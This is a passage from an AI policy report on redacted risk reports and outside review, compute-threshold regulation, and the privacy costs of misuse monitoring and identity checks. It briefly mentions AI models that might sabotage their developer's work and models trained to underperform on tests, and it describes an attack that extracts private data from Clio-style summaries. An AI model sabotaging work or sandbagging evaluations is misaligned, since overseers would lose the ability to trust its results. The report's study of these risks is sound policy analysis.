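A company can also publish a report with the dangerous passages removed and show the full version to an outsider. Anthropic has gone furthest with this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for redaction. The company promises to mark every redaction, aims to give a brief reason for each, and shares the full report with at least 200 employees. Any outside reviewer it commissions must judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of them matter to a disagreement with the company.

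The reviews so far have been useful. In a 2025 trial, METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and obtained further non-public evidence. Both the report and the review changed several times as a result.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and Anthropic had published the results but not the full questions. According to the review, the survey asked employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer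 as one who thought it was zero.

Anthropic had also written that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one participant had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and the model's months of public use rather than on the survey.

This is good evidence that confidential access improves scrutiny, but it has limits. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, although it removed nothing, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. METR also didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold the unpublished evidence.

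Anthropic requires a review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar. A trust that helps oversee the company can demand a review at other times. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out, however, that Anthropic had redacted an incident in that report.

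The scheme covers only catastrophic risk. Anthropic deals with other harms in separate policies, so a bias researcher has no comparable right to see what the company withholds.

### Regulators, researchers and whistleblowers

Some laws require companies to give regulators information that they can withhold from the public. Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for the models they release, but the assessments they send the state about models used inside the company are exempt from public records requests. Developers can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Under the EU's AI Act, most information about general-purpose models similarly goes to regulators. One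 exception is a public summary of the training data, which could help people discover whether a developer used their work. The EU could impose penalties only from August 2026, so it is too early to say how well this works.

Confidential reports to a regulator work well for dangerous test details, because an official can act on the details without spreading them. They work less well for evidence of discrimination, because a rejected applicant can't use that evidence unless the regulator takes up her case or a lawsuit forces its release.

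Researchers who test a model without the company's permission may break its terms of use and lose their accounts or be sued. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for AI research, in which companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. It would protect people testing for racial bias as well as people looking for jailbreaks. In 2020, a US federal judge had already held that academics who planned to test job websites for discrimination using fictitious profiles wouldn't commit a computer crime just by breaking the sites' rules.

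A promise not to sue doesn't give researchers access, though. Outside evaluators couldn't fully test Claude Fable 5 because its filters blocked their prompts. Only Amazon and IBM told Wan and colleagues whether they gave outsiders special access and roughly how many people received it. Without such figures from other companies, nobody can compare how often they give access to bias researchers and to weapons researchers.

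Employees may know about problems that no outsider would think to look for. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who work on severe safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An engineer who finds that a hiring product discriminates would have to rely on California's general protection for workers who report lawbreaking. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Its board gets regular figures on reported breaches of the policy, and publishing them would show whether employees use the system.

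Published plans also let outsiders check whether a company follows them. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* claims that Anthropic missed a deadline, set in its own policy, for discussing the risks of a new model. Whether or not the claim is right, outsiders could not have made it if the policy had been secret.

### Justified and convenient secrecy

Companies have reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to public danger. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and that publishing evidence of risk could invite more lawsuits. Protecting trade secrets can be legitimate, but it isn't a safety measure. Anthropic said it had redacted parts of its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 either to prevent misuse or to protect commercially sensitive information. Readers can't tell which reason applies to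 a given redaction unless Anthropic labels it.

Companies can safely publish some information that sounds dangerous. Anthropic and Google had both cited security as a reason to withhold other items in the Index, yet both disclosed enough about their protection against theft to get the point for it. Wan and colleagues think a company can do this with little or no loss of security. The survey questions that METR saw are a clearer example, because they would have been of no use to an attacker. They did weaken Anthropic's argument, but that doesn't prove the company withheld them from the public for this reason, since it gave them to METR voluntarily.

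A company could test whether a redaction made for public safety is needed by hiring two teams of experts to attack the model and showing the withheld passage to only one. If both teams did equally well, the passage would probably be safe to publish. For a weakness it expects to fix, the company could set a publication date in advance and let a reviewer decide whether to postpone it.

Reviewers could also look for patterns across many redactions. The company's explanation would be credible if the redactions mostly covered laboratory methods and security details. Redactions that mostly covered failed tests, complaints of bias and the origins of the training data would be protecting the company more than the public.

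## Rules triggered by training compute

California requires safety plans and risk summaries only from companies that train very large models. The law measures a model's size by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train it. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which legal duties apply.

Compute thresholds appeal to legislators mainly because they make possibly dangerous models easy to spot early, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so they can estimate the number of operations before they start. A model trained with more compute also tends to be more capable. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small developers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimated that 10^26 operations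 would cost about $70 million in rented chips, which few startups or universities can afford.

### Estimating the number of operations

A common estimate for language models is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token of text, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct that parameter.

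Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations. That is about 1/120 of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 1/1,200 of the 10^26 threshold used in California and New York. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computing would cost about $60,000. A hiring screener or a tool for making sexual images of real people could easily be this small. A model with 100 billion parameters would have to be trained on about 17 trillion tokens to cross the EU's threshold.

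### The thresholds and their duties

The EU sets its training-compute threshold in the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 51*), and California sets its own in SB 53 (reproduced by AGORA). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its amended text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| Law | Threshold | Duties above the threshold | Extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
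|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarize catastrophic risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | The same, but report incidents within 72 hours | The same, plus register with the state and pay a share of its oversight costs |

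Exceeding the EU's threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A company whose model exceeds it can argue that the model's abilities pose no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same category if it is equally capable or has an equivalent impact.

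The two American laws define a frontier model partly by a threshold of 10^26 operations, so officials can't cover a smaller model even if its results on a weapons test are worrying. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk in the future and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

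### Laws that cover smaller systems

A hiring screener that falls below these thresholds can still be subject to other laws. The EU AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, including hiring and education, apply regardless of training compute, though the EU has postponed them. New York City's audit law for hiring programs doesn't depend on compute either. The RAISE Act expressly leaves duties under other laws in place.

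Most American state laws on AI deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Some cover particular products. One New York law, described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, requires operators of AI companions to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to try to detect signs of suicidal thoughts. Another New York law, which takes effect in June 2027, restricts chatbots that manipulate or flatter minors.

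Image abuse is harder to prevent at its source. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, whatever the size of the model. But it targets the people who publish the images and the websites that host them, not whoever built the tool.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter. A model that crosses the threshold should get closer scrutiny, including tests of what it can do, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. If the tests show the model is harmless, the developer should be able to drop precautions it took earlier. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and makes a fuller assessment only if it does.

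Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test without making it much less capable, but cutting the training compute usually makes the model worse overall. The company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute was used without seeing the training data or the model's design.

They still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to make it more capable, and greater capability tends to make it riskier, but none of these links is perfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and compute affected risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A correlation of that size is enough to choose which models to examine first, but not to determine which are safe.

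Discrimination depends heavily on how people use a system, so Heim and Koessler want rules on those uses and don't think a compute threshold should be the main protection. They think privacy and copyright rules should cover general-purpose models of any size. A threshold may still help indirectly, because the most capable models have more users and a biased answer from them can do more damage. But more capable models may also make fewer mistakes, and Heim and Koessler found no data showing which effect is larger.

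### The case against

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. She points out that none of the policies justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Larger models tend to produce more abusive text and memorize more private data, but these problems appear in models far below either threshold. When she wrote, no model in use was known to exceed 10^26, so governments were preparing for future models while existing ones were already causing harm.

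Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. She lists small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM with only 8 billion parameters. But a small model can take more compute to train than a large one. By the usual estimate, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23. Comparing parameter counts alone therefore can't show that compute is a bad guide to capability. Her point that better data and training methods can replace compute is more convincing.

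Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to cover a certain top percentage of each year's models. This threshold would keep up with progress, but a company couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors released. Hooker would also combine several metrics into a risk index.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role that thresholds play in the law. This reply is stronger for the EU than for California or New York, whose laws don't cover a dangerous model at all if it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The practical importance of this gap depends on how often dangerous models fall below the threshold.

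### What has changed since 2024

Companies now get more out of a model by using additional compute after training, for example to let it reason for longer or to produce a thousand answers from which a program picks the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. However, a model as weak as GPT-4 might gain little from most of the extra compute. A threshold that also counted the compute used to run a model would be difficult to apply, since the same model could be above it for one customer and below it for another.

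Developers can also stay below a threshold through distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's outputs. New York's original law covered distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, but the amended text has no such clause. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the EU could still use its capability test. The AI Act's recitals also count compute used to generate training data, but this may not be enough to cross the threshold. Generating a trillion tokens with a trillion-parameter model, at two operations per parameter per token, would take 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU's threshold.

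A new model can also need less training compute than the one it replaces. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI relied more on post-training. Epoch expected compute to rise again with later models. A fall like this affects regulation only if it takes a model below the threshold.

Fixed thresholds will cover more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so a $70 million training run would cost about $19 million after four years. Regulators could raise the threshold to spare the smaller companies that can then afford such runs, but more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

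### Side effects on present harms

A compute threshold that exempts a biased hiring screener does not affect the screener's bias unless the threshold also changes what companies build or what regulators do.

Rules on frontier models may strengthen the largest companies, which can pay for testers and lawyers more easily than their competitors. If fewer companies supplied models, one model's bias could affect more job applicants. The revenue tiers reduce this risk by sparing smaller companies the most expensive duties. According to the California State Assembly, legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. A company that grows past $500 million still takes on all the extra duties at once, so it may decide not to train a frontier model. Researchers could test whether the laws discourage competition by tracking market shares over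 several years and counting the companies that stop just below the compute or revenue threshold.

Exempting small developers from the frontier rules lightens their burden, but a small company can build an image-abuse tool as easily as a large one. Legislators therefore need another law to deal with that harm.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) claims that compute thresholds could draw safety staff away from work on bias and misinformation, but it gives no figures for how many have moved. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them. It also employed Hooker when she wrote her essay.

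New York would be a good place to look for conflicts over staff. Its RAISE office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, when existing department staff with expertise in AI and cybersecurity were already working on the law. Some of those staff might otherwise have checked whether insurers' pricing programs discriminate. The large developers' payments can fund replacements, but only if the state can find qualified people. Staff records from before and after the law took effect would show whether other investigations lost time.

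### Other triggers

Whether a law applies can instead depend on how people use a system, how many people it reaches, how large the company is, or what the model can do in tests.

| Trigger | Example | Harm it is best at catching | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 operations in SB 53 | Catastrophic, from very capable models | Small systems in sensitive uses |
| Use | The EU's rules on AI in hiring | Present, such as discrimination | A dangerous model that its developer hasn't released |
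| Users reached | 45 million monthly users in the EU's Digital Services Act | Present, when a small fault affects many people | A weapons tool with ten users |
| Company size | $500 million in annual revenue | Neither in particular, as it mainly shows who can afford the duties | A small company with a harmful product |
| Measured capability | The EU's test for "high impact capabilities" | Catastrophic, if the tests cover weapons or loss of control | Abilities that the tests don't reveal, and most bias |

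Capability is the most direct of these measures for catastrophic risk, but developers can't test it until the model exists. The number of users is also unknown before release. Rules can therefore use training compute as the first trigger and add a capability test once the model exists.

The threshold can also vary with the training data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, one-thousandth of its general threshold. This would cover smaller models with unusually dangerous knowledge, though Cohere warned that a developer could avoid it by limiting the share of biological data.

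If training compute were the only trigger, legislators would have to lower the EU's threshold by a factor of about 120 to cover the 7-billion-parameter hiring screener. Many harmless models would then need tests for systemic risk, and regulators would have less time for the most dangerous ones. The screener's developer might have to test it for weapons knowledge and still never check whether it rejected disabled applicants.

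Layered triggers would remove this conflict because each harm could have its own rule. The screener would need a bias audit because of its use, while a frontier model would need weapons tests because of its compute and capabilities. An employer that used the frontier model to choose staff would have to meet both requirements. Legislators could then keep the compute threshold high and still protect the screener's applicants, if regulators had enough staff to enforce both rules.

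Researchers could compare triggers using the AI Incident Database. For each harmful system, they would record its training compute, use, number of users and developer's revenue, then count how many of these systems each trigger would have caught and how many harmless ones it would also have covered. Since no AI catastrophe is on record, they would need a substitute measure for catastrophic risk, such as the number of models that give substantial help with weapons in controlled tests but were trained with fewer than 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

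## Privacy costs of misuse monitoring, conversation logs and identity checks

A frontier model can help a dangerous user even if its developer follows every rule. Developers therefore monitor how people use their models, and some also check users' identities. Both practices can expose private information about users who have done nothing wrong.

### From a message to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a monitoring process that can end in a referral to the police. Software scans what users write and their account activity, using tools including classifiers, lists of blocked terms, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. When the software flags something, a trained employee reviews it along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier behavior.

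The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or refer the case for deeper investigation. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to someone else.

| Step | What the company examines | How long it keeps the data |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Messages, files and account behavior | Anthropic removes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it |
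| Flagging | The same material, which software scores for possible violations | Anthropic keeps the text for up to 2 years and the scores for up to 7 |
| Human review | The flagged chat, its context and earlier behavior | OpenAI's post gives no period |
| Account action | Signs that several accounts belong to one person | OpenAI's post gives no period |
| Police referral | The messages and account details relevant to the threat | Police copies fall under the police's own rules |

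Anthropic's retention periods come from its page *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer accounts. Anthropic applies the same limits to flagged chats on its business products. OpenAI's help pages in 2025 also listed a 30-day retention period for deleted ChatGPT conversations, with exceptions for security and legal duties.

Under Anthropic's policy, an automated flag is enough to trigger the longer period. Suppose a nurse asks which dose of insulin would be fatal, then deletes the chat. If a classifier wrongly flags the chat, the company may keep it for up to two years instead of 30 days. The policy lists no shorter period for chats that a reviewer later clears. According to an October 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company could also use flagged chats to train its safeguard models, even if the user had not agreed to other training.

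### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but hadn't told the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that software had detected the account and human reviewers had then examined it. They had not found "credible and imminent planning", which the company required for a referral to the police. After the police named the killer, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

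According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI kept a high threshold for referring users to police because it believed too many referrals would invade users' privacy and cause distress when officers arrived at someone's home unannounced.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer had to discuss a target, a method and a time to be referred to police. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* notes that the company didn't answer when asked exactly when it had changed the criteria. The minister, Evan Solomon, said he had not yet seen a detailed plan for keeping these promises, according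 to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026), and its attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI*, 2026). OpenAI is fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

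In this case, monitoring had already detected the first account, and scanning more messages or keeping them longer wouldn't have changed the reviewers' decision. People often cite the case as an argument for more monitoring, but it better supports changing the referral criteria and detecting banned users who return.

Setting a reporting threshold from one terrible miss is also hard, because under a looser rule OpenAI would also have reported every harmless person who wrote similar messages that June to the police. Canada asked OpenAI to review its previously flagged cases, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). A published count from that review would help, but nobody can be sure what the police would have done with a report seven months before the shooting.

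### What monitoring has stopped

Developers have published many examples of misuse that they found and interrupted. In February 2026, OpenAI reported banning romance scammers and several influence operations, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes one user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports, which revealed a large effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI may have protected dissidents by reading that user's conversations.

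Monitoring has also caught activity closer to catastrophic misuse. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organizations. It judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state, banned the accounts and warned those affected. The company later closed the account behind the request to make chikungunya more transmissible.

Most of these results are bans, which don't show how much harm the company prevented. A banned scammer can switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Some operations also had little effect before the bans. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says the campaign OpenAI stopped that August had apparently reached only small audiences.

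A stalking case in Florida is firmer evidence of a benefit. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's software flagged the messages, an employee read them, and the company told the FBI. A court gave him eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her or owning a gun, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian-language report based on one in Bild. The referral led to protection for a woman who might not have known about the threat.

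*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a less clear case from Brazil. OpenAI reported a farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released on condition that he wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

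If the lawyer is right, sharing less data may have made the referral less fair. Investigators need the chatbot's half of the conversation to tell whether a man who types "then I'd do it at night" is planning a murder or answering a chatbot that offered to write a thriller.

### Leaks, court orders and wrongful bans

Stored conversations can leak by accident. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. It also exposed payment details of about 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The bug was unrelated to misuse monitoring, but a similar bug that exposed flagged chats could be worse, because those chats are more likely to concern violence, sex or illness.

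A court can also override a company's promise to delete conversations. In May 2025, an American judge hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have erased. The order lasted until late September and covered people with no connection to the lawsuit. In November, the judge told OpenAI to give the newspaper's lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A short retention period protects only the conversations that a company has already deleted when such an order arrives.

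The evidence on wrongful bans and referrals comes mostly from older systems. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that automatic reports of child abuse images had caught parents who photographed a child in the bath. In 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's software had flagged a picture a San Francisco father took of his son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, which held years of email and photographs.

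AI companies could make similar mistakes, and conversation is harder to judge than a photograph. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, Fazl Barez, a safety researcher at Oxford, says current technology can't reliably distinguish a novelist planning a fictional murder from a person planning a real one. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, adds that biased training data could lead the software to flag minority groups more often. Her worry is plausible because refusals already vary with dialect and stated identity, and a wrongful flag could have a more serious result than a refusal, such as a police visit to the user's home. An auditor could test for this bias by running the same threats and jokes through a developer's flagging system in several dialects.

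### Finding trends without identifying anyone

A developer doesn't always need to know who wrote something. If it wants to learn whether more people are using its model for scams, a summary of many conversations may be enough. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes its main steps:

- A language model extracts a short description of what each user wanted and leaves out personal details.
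- The system groups similar descriptions into clusters.
- It removes clusters that contain few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations, and summarizes the rest.
- Another language model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, where 1 means that it contains details such as names.

A summary might report that several hundred people asked for help writing fake job offers, without showing any of their messages. But these protections depend on language models detecting private information. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could survive if several steps fail together. It also warns that a summary can reveal something sensitive about a community without naming anyone in it. Anthropic audits the system for such faults.

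An attacker with many accounts might also get around a minimum cluster size by submitting dozens of chats that resemble a stranger's, so that the stranger's chat lands in a cluster large enough to keep. *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack that extracts private information from summaries like Clio's.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Let M be a method that produces a result partly at random, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. The method has ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

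Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

When ε is small, a result can therefore be only slightly more likely with a person's data than without it. The rule applies to every pair of datasets, so it protects everyone equally.

Suppose a company counts the users who ask how to grow a certain bacterium. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1, so the company can hide each individual by adding noise with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, that average is 10, and a rise from 2,000 users to 3,000 would still be obvious.

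The same guarantee prevents a company from picking out one dangerous user. Suppose a man is planning an attack, and D includes his conversations while D′ leaves them out. The company wants an alarm that names him when it runs on D, but has only a one-in-a-million chance of naming him when it runs on D′. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so the alarm has at most a 1.105-in-a-million chance of naming him on D. Raising ε to 5 greatly weakens his privacy, but the chance is still at most about 1 in 6,700.

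This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so a better language model can't get around it. A developer could use differentially private statistics to detect rising interest in a pathogen, then strengthen its filters for everyone. But to ban or report someone, it has to look at individual conversations and give up the privacy guarantee for that part of its monitoring.

### Identity checks for computing power

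*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposes that companies renting out computing power should have to verify who their customers are, as banks have long had to do. A provider would identify customers who use more than a set amount, keep records about them, and report high-risk ones to the US government. This would close a gap in export controls, which can stop a foreign company from buying advanced chips but not from renting them. A provider can also cut off access to a rented chip, but not to one that has already left the country.

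Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that would cover frontier development and exempt everyone else. Such a threshold would affect few individuals' privacy, because hardly any could afford a training run large enough to reach it.

The US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule in January 2024. Cloud providers would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers, whatever the size of the account, and collect details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. They would have had to ask Americans too, to find out who was foreign. The rule would also have required reports when foreign customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

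The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reports on AI training. The part on verifying customers kept its legal basis because it relied on an earlier order, which Trump had signed in 2021.

### Identity checks for access to models

Checks on a model's users reach far more people. In 2025, OpenAI began asking some businesses that build on its models for a government ID before they could use the most advanced ones, and its program for trusted security professionals also requires one. Such checks can widen access for people who pass them, but they can also make it easier to exclude people. If Anthropic had held passport details in June 2026, it could have blocked only foreign nationals instead of suspending two models for everyone.

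People without documents can't pass these checks. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Few of them are likely to need a model for advanced security work, but the number excluded would grow if developers required ID for ordinary use.

Dissidents face a different danger, which is that a government could obtain their data from an AI company. An exiled journalist may want a model to examine spyware on her phone, and her safety may depend on keeping the discovery secret. Under OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests, the company discloses user data only in an emergency or in response to valid legal process that is consistent with international human rights norms. This is a real protection, but she has to trust the company to recognize a political prosecution presented as an ordinary fraud case.

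Users also have to trust the contractor that checks their ID. If the ID leaks, they can't change their face or date of birth the way they could change a stolen password. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside firm might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The firm had handled appeals from people whose age Discord doubted.

### Ways to reduce the cost

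Deleting data early is the simplest protection. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require social media and AI chatbot services to destroy the personal information they collect for certain age checks as soon as the check is complete. When a social media service takes down a violent or extremist post, the bill's text, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would require the service to keep a copy for one year and then destroy it. A fixed deletion date would also suit flagged conversations, with a much earlier date for those that a reviewer clears.

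Deleting logs sooner makes monitoring less accurate, though. Barez argues that a company can identify a credible threat only from patterns across several sessions, and OpenAI says some risks become clear only over time. A reviewer who can see three months of chats may realize that the user is writing a novel and close the case. The longer record protects the user from a wrongful report but exposes more of their life to the reviewer. As a compromise, companies could keep long records only for accounts that software has flagged more than once. Researchers could test this on old cases by having reviewers decide them again using only the last 30 days of chats, then counting how many decisions change.

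Requiring a warrant would limit what the police receive. A company that voluntarily reports a user to the police can pass on conversations that officers might otherwise need a judge's permission to read. It could instead send a short alert and release the text only after a judge approves, with an exception for emergencies. The delay might be acceptable for a threat that unfolds over months. An imminent attack would fall under the exception, so the protection would depend on companies and police judging honestly whether an attack was imminent.

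Anonymous credentials let people prove something about themselves without revealing who they are. An early method, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised in the 1980s, uses a blind signature. An issuer, such as a professional body, has a public key (n, e) and a secret number d, which are related so that (x^e)^d = x for any x when all arithmetic is done modulo n. The user and the issuer then follow these steps:

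- The user picks a random token m and a random number r, and sends m · r^e to the issuer.
- The issuer checks her identity and returns (m · r^e)^d, which equals m^d · r.
- She divides by r and gets m^d, the issuer's signature on a token it has never seen.
- She gives m and m^d to the AI developer, which uses the public key to confirm that (m^d)^e = m.

The developer learns that the issuer approved someone, but not whom. Even if the two later compare records, they can't connect the token to that person's name.

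The cloud company Cloudflare has used a related scheme, Privacy Pass, since 2017 so that people don't have to prove repeatedly that they are human. In 2025, the EU began testing an app that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing anything else. These uses show that the technology works at scale for simple facts, but it is much harder to certify whether someone will misuse a powerful model.

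Perfect anonymity would also make bans useless, because a banned user could return with a new token. Some newer designs give each person one fixed pseudonym per service, so the company can recognize a returning user without learning their name. Such a pseudonym might have let OpenAI block the Tumbler Ridge killer's second account. OpenAI still couldn't have told the police who she was unless the issuer had kept a way to trace her, and that would be another record that could be stolen or subpoenaed. People without identity documents would need an issuer that accepts other evidence, such as a clinic vouching for its staff.

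On-device checks would scan messages on the user's own phone and report only those that match a dangerous pattern. Apple planned a similar check for known child abuse images in 2021, but dropped it the next year after critics warned that governments could demand scans for other material. The idea suits chatbots even less well, because frontier models run on the developer's computers, which receive the user's messages anyway, and someone running an open-weight model at home could delete the scanner.

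### From rare catastrophes to ordinary policing

OpenAI's monitoring has covered ordinary offenses from early on, since the company's rules also forbid harassment, property damage and other illegal activity. It therefore differs from the system critics fear, one built to catch terrorists that ends up reporting shoplifters. By far the most reports concern child abuse. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. In the third quarter, it made a little more than two referrals a day to police over possible violence.

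OpenAI explains that a child abuse report can include details of the user and the victim as well as the material itself, and that the center passes it to the police. Several reports can concern the same person, so the total overstates the number of suspects. Even so, monitoring clearly helps people whom AI or its users harm now. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* also describes a tool the company released in November 2026 to help others detect child abuse material.

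The evidence on self-harm is weaker. OpenAI directs suicidal users to helplines and doesn't automatically tell the police about them, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. OpenAI may alert the parents of a teenager in acute distress. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports "encouraging engagement from families", but engagement doesn't show whether fewer teenagers came to harm. An alert could endanger a child whose parent is the cause of the distress.

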